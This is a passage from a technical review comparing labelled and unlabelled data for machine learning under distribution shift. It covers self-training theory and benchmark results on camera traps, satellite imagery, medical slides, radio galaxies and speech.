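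Real photographs do not follow known distributions. Sinha and Belkin assumed that the learner's model of each class is off by a small amount ε. Under this assumption, the excess error falls quickly only until it reaches about ε. After that it falls as 1/√*m*, and more unlabelled examples do not restore the faster rate.

Whether unlabelled data help also depends on the gap between the clusters. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) point out in *Unlabeled data* that with enough labels the unlabelled data aren't needed, because the labels alone reveal the gap. With few labels and a narrow gap, supervised learning can fail where a learner that knew the clusters would succeed. The unlabelled set also has to be large enough to resolve the gap. In Mey and Loog's version of the result, the smallest gap that *u* examples can resolve shrinks roughly as *u* to the power −1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions.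 Resolving a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. A team therefore has a better chance of finding clusters in a small set of learned features than in raw pixels.

### What remains without assumptions

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked how much unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed without assuming any link between the distribution of inputs and their labels. For each input distribution, they considered the labelling that is hardest to learn. They proved that for simple rules on a line, such as "everything above this value is a fox", even full knowledge of a smooth input distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They conjectured that something similar holds in general.

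They also warned that common methods can mislead even when each class forms a single clean group. For example, if two equal bell curves have centres less than two standard deviations apart, the combined data form a single hump. The best boundary runs through the middle of the hump and gets 18% wrong when the centres are 1.8 standard deviations apart. A method that looks for a boundary where data are sparse would move it to one edge, put nearly everything in one class and get about 50% wrong.

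The conjecture is false in general. In an example that Mey and Loog describe, all the inputs lie on an unknown closed curve, and each half of the curve has a different label. A learner that knows the curve has to find only the two points where the label changes, but a learner with only labelled data has to allow for every possible curve, and no finite number of labels guarantees success. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) constructs tasks in which a learner that knows the input distribution quickly reaches a low error, while any supervised learner can do no better than guessing on some of them. For simple sets of rules, the conjecture holds with small changes, but the "constant" can still be large because it can grow with the complexity of the rules the learner considers.

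Two papers from 2026 examine how much of this advantage anyone could rely on in practice. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 possible inputs, all but 100 of which have the same label. If every input is equally likely, a learner that sees one label and assigns it to every input has an expected error of about 2%. If most of the inputs it meets are among the 100 exceptions, the same learner could be wrong nearly every time. Unlabelled inputs can distinguish the two situations, because inputs repeat sooner when a few of them dominate, but this takes on the order of √10,000 = 100 inputs. With fewer, the learner's expected error may still be about 2%, but nobody can certify it.

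Dughmi and Pour then compared supervised learners only with guarantees that unlabelled data can certify. If some learner has a certified error with *m* examples, a supervised learner can come within a constant factor of that error using on the order of *m*² labels, and in general it cannot manage with many fewer. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) shows that a semi-supervised learner can do this with *m* labels and on the order of *m*² unlabelled examples. Ignoring constants, 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled inputs could match 10,000 labels. However, they proved that no efficient general-purpose method can achieve this if it learns about the possible rules only by asking which one best fits a given set of labels. Their results also assume that inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution, so they do not cover new sites.

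### Whether labels cause inputs

The direction of cause and effect offers another way to predict whether unlabelled data will help. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, predicted that unlabelled data can help when the label causes the input, but not when the input causes the label. They assumed that a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect.

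Suppose a system predicts landslides from rainfall and soil measurements. The inputs are the causes, *p*(*x*) describes the weather and the soil, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes how slopes fail. A million more weather records would show nothing about which conditions bring a slope down. In a camera-trap photograph, the animal causes the picture. The mechanism is *p*(*x* | *y*), what each species looks like, and the distribution of photographs is a mixture of these:

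*p*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

Unlabelled photographs therefore carry information about the species they show. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many classifiers work in this direction, inferring cause from effect. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), a meta-analysis of published semi-supervised benchmarks supported the prediction, and later work found similar results for language.

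Under distribution shift, this unfortunately means that unlabelled data are most promising in tasks where the right answer for a given input may change between source and target. The same theory predicts that *p*(*y* | *x*) stays constant across conditions when inputs cause labels, but it gives no such assurance for photographs. Mey and Loog add that unlabelled inputs can help even when *p*(*x*) carries no information about *p*(*y* | *x*), because they show which cases are common, and a simple model can reduce its overall error by fitting those cases best.

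### Two clusters and a moving boundary

A small example shows how a shift in the data can stop self-training from helping. Suppose a classifier separates badgers from foxes using one score, and the two species are equally common. At the old sites, badgers' scores are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and foxes' between 5 and 7. The classifier puts its boundary at 4, halfway between the two averages. At a new site, a paler background adds the same amount to every score. The old classifier acts as the teacher and labels the new photographs. The student then puts its boundary halfway between the averages of the two pseudo-labelled groups.

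| Added to every score | Badgers | Foxes | Teacher's accuracy | Student's boundary | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8–3.8 | 5.8–7.8 | 100% | 4.80 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.5–4.5 | 6.5–8.5 | 87.5% | 5.05 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 3.5–5.5 | 7.5–9.5 | 62.5% | 5.32 | 95.5% |
| 4.0 | 5–7 | 9–11 | 50% | None | 50% |

With a shift of 1.5, a quarter of the badgers score above 4, so the teacher labels them "fox". The "badger" group averages 3.25 and the "fox" group 6.85, which puts the student's boundary at 5.05, in the gap between the species. A shift of 2.5 takes two rounds, and the second moves the boundary to 6.33, which classifies every animal correctly. The example favours self-training because the student can only move one boundary, whereas a large neural network could learn the teacher's individual mistakes.

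With a shift of 4, badgers have the scores that foxes used to have, so the teacher labels every animal "fox" and the student gets no examples labelled "badger". More photographs or more rounds would not fix this. Nor would a confidence threshold, because the badgers are now as far from the old boundary as the foxes once were. The unlabelled scores still form two distinct groups, so the cluster assumption holds, and a few labels from the new site would be enough to show which group is which.

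### Gradual self-training

The same shift of 4 is harmless if it happens in five steps of 0.8 and the team has unlabelled photographs from each step. At every step the current boundary still separates the species, so the pseudo-labels are all correct and the boundary moves by 0.8. It ends at 8, halfway between the badgers and the foxes.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed this procedure, which is known as gradual self-training. As *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes it, the classifier at step *t* is

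*h*ₜ = the *f* that minimises Σ loss(*f*(*x*), *h*ₜ₋₁(*x*)) over the unlabelled inputs *x* from step *t*

Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on how fast errors can grow. It applies when the classes stay separable and equally common, and no example moves further in one step than the margin, the distance that training keeps between the examples and the boundary. If the shift per step is a fraction *r* of the margin, the loss after each step is at most 2/(1 − *r*) times the loss before it, plus terms for sampling error and the best achievable loss. The example has a margin of 1 and steps of 0.8, so the factor is 10. That does no damage when the starting loss is zero, but a loss of 1% could become 10% in one step. They also constructed cases in which the loss doubles every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data.

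They tested the method on two image tasks. The first was to classify the gender of American high-school students in 2,000 yearbook portraits from 1969 to 1973, using 2,000 labelled portraits from 1905 to 1935 and unlabelled ones from the decades between. The second was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, with labels only for nearly upright digits.

| Training | Portraits | Rotated digits |
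|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the target images | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training, in order | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The order in which the model was trained on the images mattered far more than the images themselves. Switching off regularisation, the techniques that limit how freely a model fits its training data, also cut accuracy from 82.6% to 76.5% on portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on digits in a separate set of runs. Using soft labels, which are the model's own predicted probabilities, gave 80.1% on portraits and 44.1% on digits, because training a model to match its own probabilities changes it little.

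Gradual self-training fails if the proportion of new images changes gradually but the images themselves do not. Kumar and colleagues mixed upright digits with a rising share of fully rotated ones, and accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as for self-training directly on the target. The method might suit a camera that stays in one place while the seasons change, but it would not suit one moved to another valley, and mixing photographs from the old and new sites in changing proportions would not supply the missing intermediate images.

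Sometimes the target data include their own intermediate cases. Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, displaced the objects in CIFAR-10 images by varying amounts and ran several rounds of self-training on the model's most confident predictions. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 80.8%, probably because the slightly displaced images came first and prepared the model for the rest. When they blurred every target image equally, there were no easy cases to start from, and accuracy fell from 35.1% to 31.1%. Their method, which creates intermediate examples by blending the features of source and target images, reached 54.5% on the blurred images.

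### Robustness to adversarial changes

The strongest theoretical case that unlabelled data improve robustness concerns adversarial examples. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied a model in which each input is a list of *d* numbers and the two classes scatter around opposite centres. A classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Random noise tends to cancel out in the sum, but an adversary that can change every number by up to ε pushes each one in the direction that hurts the classifier, so the effects of small errors in thousands of weights add up.

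Getting the weights precise enough takes more data. If *n*₀ examples are enough for reasonable ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy takes more by a factor on the order of

ε² × √(*d* / *n*₀)

For images of 150,000 numbers, with *n*₀ at 15 and ε at half the typical size of a number in the class centres, the factor is about 25. The extra examples do not need human labels, because a teacher trained on the *n*₀ labels is right more often than not, and averaging over many pseudo-labelled examples still gives the right weights. If 10% of the pseudo-labels were wrong at random, the average would shrink by 20% but keep its direction. Checking whether a prediction stays the same after a small change to the image also requires no label, because it only compares two of the model's own answers.

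The experiments agreed with the theory. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from a web collection to CIFAR-10 and beat the previous best robust accuracy by more than five points. On SVHN, adding extra training images without their labels produced gains of 4 to 10 points, within a point of the gains from the same images with labels.

This does not carry over directly to a new site, for three reasons. First, adversarial changes are small and follow a known rule, so a training program can generate them with little risk of changing the correct answer, but it cannot generate the next valley's vegetation, light and camera angle in the same way. Second, the unlabelled images in the adversarial experiments resembled the labelled ones, so the teacher labelled most of them correctly, whereas under natural shift the teacher is least reliable on the images it has to label. Third, Taori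 and colleagues found almost no relation between robustness to adversarial examples and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

### How self-training goes wrong

The most common failure is compounding error, in which the student adds its own mistakes to the teacher's. Kumar and colleagues show that this can double a classifier's loss in one round of self-training, even without any shift. Abnar and colleagues observed compounding error on blurred images. As it happens, the student agrees more and more with its pseudo-labels and grows more confident, while its accuracy on labelled target photographs falls. This is easy to miss because training curves that use only pseudo-labels will look healthy throughout.

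Another failure is collapse onto the common classes. Suppose 1,000 new photographs show 900 badgers and 100 polecats, and the teacher recognises every badger but labels 60 of the polecats "badger". The student then trains on labels that are 4% polecat instead of 10%. It will probably predict "polecat" even less often than the teacher did, and the next student less often still. If the students stop predicting "polecat" altogether, overall accuracy falls only from 94% to 90%, but macro F1 falls from 0.77 to 0.47. The sign of collapse is that the predicted share of rare species shrinks from one round to the next.

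Self-training can also help some groups and hurt others. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2022), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found that groups with high baseline accuracy tend to gain most from semi-supervised learning, while groups with low baseline accuracy may gain little or even lose. The likely reason is that the teacher's labels are better for the groups it already handles well. They measure this with a benefit ratio:

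(semi-supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (accuracy if every example had a label − baseline accuracy)

If accuracy on badgers rose from 80% to 88%, and full labelling would give 90%, the ratio for badgers would be 0.8. If accuracy on polecats fell from 50% to 47%, and full labelling would give 70%, their ratio would be −0.15. An average over all photographs would hide the loss on polecats. Such losses show up only when accuracy is measured separately by species, site or time of day.

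A mismatch between the labelled and unlabelled pools is the failure a team can most easily look for in advance. Calderon-Ramirez and Oala (2021), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, trained a semi-supervised method, MixMatch, to recognise five handwritten digits from 150 labelled images, and changed only the unlabelled pool. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs:

| Unlabelled pool | Accuracy |
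|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 64.5% |
| The same five digits | 83.1% |
| Everyday objects (Tiny ImageNet) | 80.4% |
| The other five digits | 79.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 76.5% |
| Speckled noise | 56.3% |
| Random noise | 54.2% |

Pools of mismatched images still helped, probably because the network learned something about shapes from them, but pure noise lowered accuracy by about ten points. Photographs of objects worked better than photographs of digits, so a person's sense of which data are related is a poor guide. Calderon-Ramirez and Oala measured each pool's distance from the labelled data using the features of a network trained on ImageNet. In seven of nine settings, the best mismatched pool was one of the two closest. This distance can be computed before training and without labels.

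### The dispute over unseen classes

The wildlife team's memory cards will also contain images of things its classifier has no label for, such as cows and people. Researchers disagree about how much harm these unseen classes do.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*, replaced a growing share of the unlabelled pool with mismatched images while keeping its size fixed. They found that unseen classes did more damage on average than a shift in the distribution of known classes, and that popular methods could fall well below the supervised baseline. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, criticise this kind of design, though without naming the 2024 paper. In a pool of fixed size, each unseen-class image replaces a known-class one,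 so accuracy may fall because the model has fewer known-class images to learn from. The 2025 study held the known-class images constant while adding unseen-class ones, and concluded that unseen classes do not necessarily do harm.

Their criticism of the design is right, but their own results weaken the conclusion. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results, from 100 labels, with those of Jia and colleagues. "Lowest accuracy" is the worst result at any level of mismatch.

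| Method | He: no unseen classes | He: all unseen images added | Jia: no unseen classes | Jia: lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 61.7% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Basic pseudo-labelling | 67.7% | 65.4% | 70.8% | 67.6% |
| Π-Model | 66.7% | 63.0% | 70.3% | 65.4% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% | 70.5% | 47.9% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 63.8% | 80.6% | 61.4% |
| SoftMatch | 76.4% | 60.7% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
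| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 44.0% | 81.5% | 64.0% |

FixMatch and FreeMatch had larger drops in accuracy when He and colleagues kept the useful images in the pool, which suggests that losing those images did not cause most of the earlier damage. The two studies had different set-ups, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the result was similar on CIFAR-100. With 1,000 labels, FixMatch fell from 44.1% to 17.6% there, against a baseline of 42.2%.

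Unseen classes did not always do much harm in He and colleagues' experiments. Basic pseudo-labelling and the Π-Model lost only a few points, which they attribute to unlabelled images having little effect on these methods in the first place. Adding a modest number of images from one unseen class even raised FixMatch from 61.2% to 71.0%. However, the baseline for that gain was oddly low. Without any unseen classes, FixMatch was no better than supervised training, whereas Sohn and colleagues had reached about 95% on all ten classes with 250 labels. The networks may not have trained for long enough, and it is unclear how unseen classes would affect a fully trained FixMatch. Until someone tests that, a team that uses a threshold-based method should remove unseen classes from its pool or give them a label of their own.

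### Checks on a few hundred labelled photographs

A few hundred labelled photographs from the new sites are enough to catch most of these failures. The figures below use invented counts and assume that the team keeps 300 randomly chosen photographs, one per burst and from many cameras, out of training.

1. **Test the teacher before training a student.** If 180 of the 300 pass the confidence threshold and 162 of those labels are right, the pseudo-labels are about 90% accurate, give or take 4.4 points. The team should also look at each species separately. If most badgers come out as "fox", self-training is likely to lock in the mistake, and the money is better spent on badger labels.
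2. **Count what the classifier has no name for.** If 30 photographs show cows, people or unknown species, about 10% of the pool does too, give or take 3.4 points. The number that pass the threshold shows how many would enter training under a false name.
3. **See whether similar photographs share a species.** For each labelled photograph, the team can use a pre-trained network's features to find the most similar one from a different camera. If the two show the same species hardly more often than chance, the cluster assumption probably fails for those features.
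4. **Compare predicted and true shares after every round.** If foxes make up 20% of the labelled sample, the margin is about 4.5 points. A student that predicts 9% foxes across the whole pool is collapsing.
5. **Compare the student with the supervised baseline on the same photographs.** If the student alone is right on 30 and the baseline alone on 15, the student leads by five points, give or take 4.3. For a species with only 30 photographs, the margin can approach 20 points, so the test will catch only a severe loss.

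If the team also uses these photographs to decide when to stop self-training, it should split them by camera, as for any other tuning.

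## Labels against unlabelled data on real image shifts

The most direct way to compare labels with unlabelled data is to train on the same extra images twice, once without their labels and once with them. Sagawa and colleagues did this for two WILDS image tasks, satellite images and camera traps. People had already labelled the extra images, so the team withheld those labels from the semi-supervised methods and then used them to train an ordinary supervised model. The supervised result is a rough upper limit for self-training, since a perfect teacher would produce the same labels.

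### How the comparison worked

In the satellite task, a model identifies which of 62 types of building or land use an image shows. The 76,863 labelled training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018. The extra pool has 173,208 images from the same years as the test images, but from other locations. The score is the model's accuracy in its worst region out of Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

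The camera-trap task uses the WILDS split described earlier, plus an extra 819,120 photographs from cameras that took none of the test photographs. The score is macro F1. A worst-camera score would be unreliable because, as *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes, a few cameras have only a handful of photographs and a single error could decide the result.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the supervised baseline with basic pseudo-labelling, FixMatch, Noisy Student, CORAL, DANN and SwAV. CORAL and DANN aim to give a network's features similar distributions in source and target. CORAL penalises differences between the averages and covariances of the two sets of features, while DANN penalises features that let a second classifier tell the domains apart. SwAV is a self-supervised pre-training method that sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put altered copies of the same image in the same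 cluster. Ordinary training on the labelled images follows.

The researchers tried ten random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. They kept the combination that scored best on labelled images from the validation domains, which differ from both the training and the test conditions. Methods that use unlabelled data got about twice as much computing as the baseline. The researchers trained the baseline on strongly distorted images too, which makes it fair by the standards of Oliver and colleagues. To save computing, they did not tune SwAV's pre-training stage, so SwAV might do better than its scores suggest. Tuning also used 19,915 labelled satellite images and 14,961 labelled camera-trap photographs that no model trained on, and a team copying the method would have to pay for its own labelled images.

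The table gives the scores in the new conditions, averaged over at least three training runs.

| Training method | Satellite images, worst-region accuracy (%) | Camera traps, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Basic pseudo-labelling | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV pre-training | 36.3 | 29.0 |
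| Supervised, with true labels for the extra images | 58.7 | 44.0 |

On the satellite images, the true labels gained 23.9 points over the baseline and Noisy Student gained 3.0, so Noisy Student closed about 13% of the gap. This is the same calculation as Zhu, Luo and Liu's benefit ratio. SwAV closed about 6%, and the other four methods did slightly worse than the baseline. On the camera traps, the true labels gained 11.8 points, but no method using unlabelled photographs beat the baseline, so none of them closed any of the gap.

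The 13% is uncertain. If each satellite score is an average of three runs, the 3.0-point gain has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the share could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Even 20% is a small part of the gain from labels.

### What the true labels added

The satellite labels all came from the target period, and they more than tripled the labelled training set. Sagawa and colleagues used 710,668 camera-trap labels, more than five times the original number, all from cameras outside the test sites. The gain of 11.8 points therefore came from more numerous and more varied source labels. This fits the expectation of Beery and colleagues that variety helps only with many more than ten sites.

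Labels from the target can help far more than a larger number of labels from elsewhere. One text task in the same study is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by new reviewers, scored by the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Adding 268,761 labelled reviews by the target reviewers raised this accuracy from 54.2% to 56.4%. Adding 2.9 million labelled reviews by other people gave 54.7%, a gain within the variation between runs.

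The camera-trap comparison favours the true labels in two ways. For the supervised model, the researchers removed 108,452 photographs, 13% of the pool, because they showed species missing from the labelled training and test sets. The methods without labels probably kept those photographs and so risked being harmed by the unseen classes. The supervised model also trained for twice as long, because it needed more time to converge. These differences may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

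FixMatch may also have had too little training. The published settings imply about 32,000 weight updates on each of the two tasks, while Sohn and colleagues used about a million, with larger batches. The WILDS networks for these tasks needed fewer updates because they were pretrained on ImageNet, but a longer run might still have scored better.

The study does not compare costs, but they can be roughly estimated for the satellite images. If every extra label helped equally, a gain of 3.0 points would take 13% of the 173,208 labels, or about 22,000. Early labels usually help more than later ones, so the actual number is probably lower. At Roboflow's price per tag, 22,000 labels would cost about $1,100. A Noisy Student run took less than a day on one graphics processor, so ten tuning runs would cost at most about $600 at a quarter of the AWS price for a machine with four.

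At these prices, unlabelled images would save the team at most a few hundred dollars, and the cost of an engineer's time would soon cancel that out. They would save more if labels were expensive. Labelling land use takes map data as well as trained crowd workers, and at $1 a label, 22,000 labels would cost $22,000. A team that already has a working self-training pipeline would also spend much less on engineering.

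### Where unlabelled images helped

Unlabelled images helped most on the tumour slides, where the pool consisted of patches from the test hospital itself.

| Training method | Accuracy at the new hospital | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no distorted images | 70.8% | 7.2 |
| Supervised baseline | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 4.9 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 1.7 |
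| SwAV pre-training | 91.4% | 2.0 |

SwAV gained 9.4 points over the baseline and made the results much more consistent. Nobody ran the supervised model with true labels for these patches, so we don't know exactly how much of the gap to that model SwAV closed. It closed at least half, because perfect accuracy would be only 18 points above the baseline.

Part of the gain from SwAV may come from a weak starting point. The tumour model was the only one of the three image classifiers that did not begin with ImageNet training, so SwAV supplied both general visual features and exposure to the new hospital's slides. Distorting the training images helped more than SwAV, with a gain of 11.2 points. The distortions include colour changes, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals. Koh and colleagues gained almost the same amount, nearly twelve points, by labelling one slide from the target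 hospital. This suggests that a team should try suitable distortions before labelling more data or using self-training.

The other methods did worse than the baseline on the tumour slides, and basic pseudo-labelling reached only 67.7%. A difference in class balance may have contributed. Half of the labelled patches show a tumour, but Sagawa and colleagues expect that only about 5% of the unlabelled ones do. Because of this label shift, the teacher will tend to label too many of the unlabelled patches as tumours.

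### Where they did not

Unlabelled images brought no gain in poverty mapping or wheat-head detection. Poverty mapping estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images, and the test covers countries absent from the labelled training data. The score is the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. The baseline scored 0.49. SwAV scored 0.45, Noisy Student 0.42 and FixMatch 0.30, even with 55,275 unlabelled images from the test countries. In the wheat task, a model draws boxes around the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The baseline scored 50.5. Noisy Student scored 49.3 and basic pseudo-labelling 42.7, again with unlabelled images from the test fields.

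Sagawa and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to image distortions. FixMatch, Noisy Student and SwAV all depend on altering an image without changing its correct label. Rotation and colour changes usually preserve the label of a photograph of a single subject. In wheat detection, cropping or shifting the picture can move or remove the bounding boxes, so the researchers left distortions out. This removed the noise that Xie and colleagues had found essential to Noisy Student.

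The type of task matters too, because pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold needs a class probability, which a model that predicts a wealth index does not produce. This requirement cannot explain why SwAV failed at poverty mapping, because SwAV's pre-training does not depend on the final task. The images may be part of the reason, since they include wavelengths beyond visible light and researchers have developed most of these methods on ordinary colour photographs.

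Access to target images probably explains part of the difference between the three classification tasks. Noisy Student and SwAV both helped when the unlabelled images came from the target hospital or the target years, but not on the camera traps, where they came from other cameras. The tasks differ in many other ways, which weakens the comparison, and poverty mapping shows that target images alone are not enough. FixMatch failed even with target images. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that updating the pseudo-labels in every batch does harm, which is consistent with the ImageNet results of Xie and colleagues.

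To check that their versions of the methods worked, they also tested them on DomainNet, a standard test in which a model learns from photographs and must recognise sketches. FixMatch raised accuracy on the sketches from 35.9% to 50.2%, and every other method except CORAL beat the baseline. The tuning for this check used the true labels of the target images, as is common in published work, so the gains are larger than a team without those labels could expect. Even so, the check shows that a method can greatly improve accuracy on sketches and then fail on camera traps. The wildlife team should therefore give little weight to a method's results on artificial benchmarks.

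### Results since 2021

The 2021 networks were small by current standards, and later work has raised the scores mainly by starting from larger pre-trained models. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large pre-trained model with ordinary training on the source labels reached 46.1% on the satellite images and a macro F1 of 41.4 on the camera traps. These scores are 11.3 and 9.2 points above the 2021 baselines, far larger gains than any method got from unlabelled images on those tasks.

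AutoFT searches for the best mix of nine training losses and penalties. It scores each candidate on 1,000 labelled images from the validation domains and then trains on the source labels. With a large model, it reached 51.8% on the satellite images and 52.0 on the camera traps. A mid-sized model did nearly as well on the camera traps with 200 tuning images (37.2) as with 1,000 (38.3) or 10,000 (37.8), so a team does not need all 14,961 validation labels that WILDS provides.

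Other methods use a few unlabelled images from the place where the system will work. *Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) trained a second network to read 16 unlabelled photographs from a new camera and produce an adapter, a small set of changes to a pre-trained model's weights. The adapter needs no further training at the new site, and four photographs gave about 97% of the score that 16 gave. The paper also reports scores for two earlier methods of this kind, DA-MergeLoRA and L2C, which comes from *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025). *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used only source labels and limited how far training could change what the pre-trained model had learned.

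| Model and method | Target images used | Satellite, worst region (%) | Camera traps, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 network, supervised baseline | None | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| 2021 network, true labels for the extra images | See above | 58.7 | 44.0 |
| Mid-sized, ordinary training (Morelli and colleagues) | None | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| Mid-sized, limited changes (Morelli and colleagues) | None | 42.8 | 38.1 |
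| Mid-sized, Proposal2Adapter | 16 unlabelled | 46.5 | 39.2 |
| Mid-sized, DA-MergeLoRA | A few unlabelled | 52.3 | 33.6 |
| Large, L2C | A few unlabelled | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| Large, AutoFT | None | 51.8 | 52.0 |

On the camera traps, the best of these models beat the 2021 result with true labels, without using any of the extra labels. On the satellite images, the best score is still more than six points below the corresponding 2021 result. A better model can therefore replace many more labels on one task than on another.

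The new models beat the old upper limit, but they might still improve with more labels. Kamakshidasan and colleagues tested this on the camera traps by adding labelled photographs from 1,264 of the extra cameras. Macro F1 rose from 39.2 to 43.6 for one version of their method, from 37.8 to 44.4 for another, and from 44.9 to 49.3 with a large model. These gains of 4.4 to 6.6 points are smaller than the 11.8-point gain in 2021, but they are still substantial.

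Unlabelled photographs also look more useful than they did in 2021. The two versions of Proposal2Adapter scored 2.6 and 4.0 points above ordinary training of the same mid-sized model. The method differs from ordinary training in other ways, so the photographs may not account for the whole gain. They came from the test cameras, unlike the 2021 pool. For the wildlife team, a few photographs from each new site may help more than a large archive from somewhere else.

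In the same study, macro F1 rose by 11.35 points when the number of training cameras increased from 53 to 212. The number of photographs also grew, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more varied labelled data from the effect of more data. However, the scores kept rising even when every subset of cameras included all the species.

### Radio galaxies

Astronomy is closer to a small team's situation, with few labels, expensive experts and a huge unlabelled archive. Radio galaxies emit jets that radio telescopes can detect, and astronomers sort the galaxies into two types by where the jets are brightest. Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues (2022), in *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, trained FixMatch on small numbers of labelled images from a catalogue of 1,256. In one experiment, the unlabelled images were the rest of that catalogue's training images. In the other, they were 20,000 images from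 a second catalogue, which drew almost entirely on the same telescope survey but selected its galaxies differently.

| Labelled training images | Supervised baseline | FixMatch, same catalogue | FixMatch, other catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 80.8% | 75.5% |
| 101 | 81.6% | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| 203 | 84.1% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| 301 | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| 393 | 86.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |

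Unlabelled images from the same catalogue helped only within a narrow range of label counts. With 10 labels the teacher was too poor to be useful, and with 393 the baseline was ahead. The largest gain was 4.6 points, to 80.8%, with 50 labels. The baseline needs roughly 90 labels to reach that accuracy, so about 800 unlabelled images replaced around 40 labels. The 50-label runs also used 53 labelled images to decide when to stop training.

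Images from the other catalogue mostly lowered accuracy, although there were 25 times as many of them. Slijepcevic and colleagues suspected that the mix of galaxy types was the cause. A classifier trained on all the labels predicted that one type heavily outnumbered the other in the new pool. To test this explanation, they removed unlabelled images of one type at a time from the first catalogue. Accuracy fell as the pool became more lopsided, whichever type they removed. This supports the explanation but does not show that imbalance caused the whole loss.

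The test images came from the same catalogue as the labelled ones, so the experiment may underestimate the benefit of the larger pool. A model trained on that pool might do slightly worse on the old catalogue but better on the galaxies that future surveys will find.

Slijepcevic and colleagues also measured how similar the two catalogues were, using a trained network's features much as Calderon-Ramirez and Oala did. Accuracy was higher when the pools were more alike (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.92), but the results were so noisy that the pattern only showed after 30 runs per setting. The measure could help a team discard a very unsuitable pool, but it could not replace a test on labelled images.

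The choice of images to label mattered more than the unlabelled data. The astronomers who built the catalogue had marked each label as confident or uncertain. With 50 confident labels, the supervised baseline reached 81.9%, more than FixMatch achieved with 50 mixed labels and the unlabelled images. With 50 uncertain labels, the baseline reached 68.5%. FixMatch added almost nothing to either result. Finding images that can be labelled confidently takes expert time, because an expert has to look at each one first, but a team can ask its ecologists to skip doubtful photographs when they label the first few dozen.

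## The same comparison in speech, driving and medicine

A new camera site can have animals that a classifier has no label for. Speech recognition avoids this problem because words are spelled with the same letters wherever they are spoken. The sound changes with the microphone, background noise and accent, and the choice of words changes somewhat too. Researchers score a system by its word error rate, which is the number of words it adds, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

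### Unlabelled audio from the target domain

*Robust wav2vec 2.0* (Hsu, Sriram and colleagues, 2021) measured how much unlabelled recordings help when the transcripts come from a different domain than the speech the system must recognise. wav2vec 2.0 is a self-supervised method that hides stretches of a recording and trains a network to distinguish the sound that belongs in each gap from 100 sounds taken from other gaps, then trains it on transcribed speech in the ordinary way. The researchers pre-trained the network on every combination of three datasets, which held about 960 hours of audiobooks, 450 hours of TED talks and 2,300 hours of telephone calls. They then trained each version on ten hours of transcribed speech from one of the three.

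The table gives word error rates for models all pre-trained on the two domains other than the test domain. Where the transcripts came from one of those two domains, the table shows the lower of the two error rates.

| Test recordings | Nothing from the target | Unlabelled target audio | Ten hours of target transcripts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 28.9% | 16.9% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
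| Audiobooks | 20.5% | 13.6% | 14.4% | 10.4% |
| TED talks | 10.6% | 9.7% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

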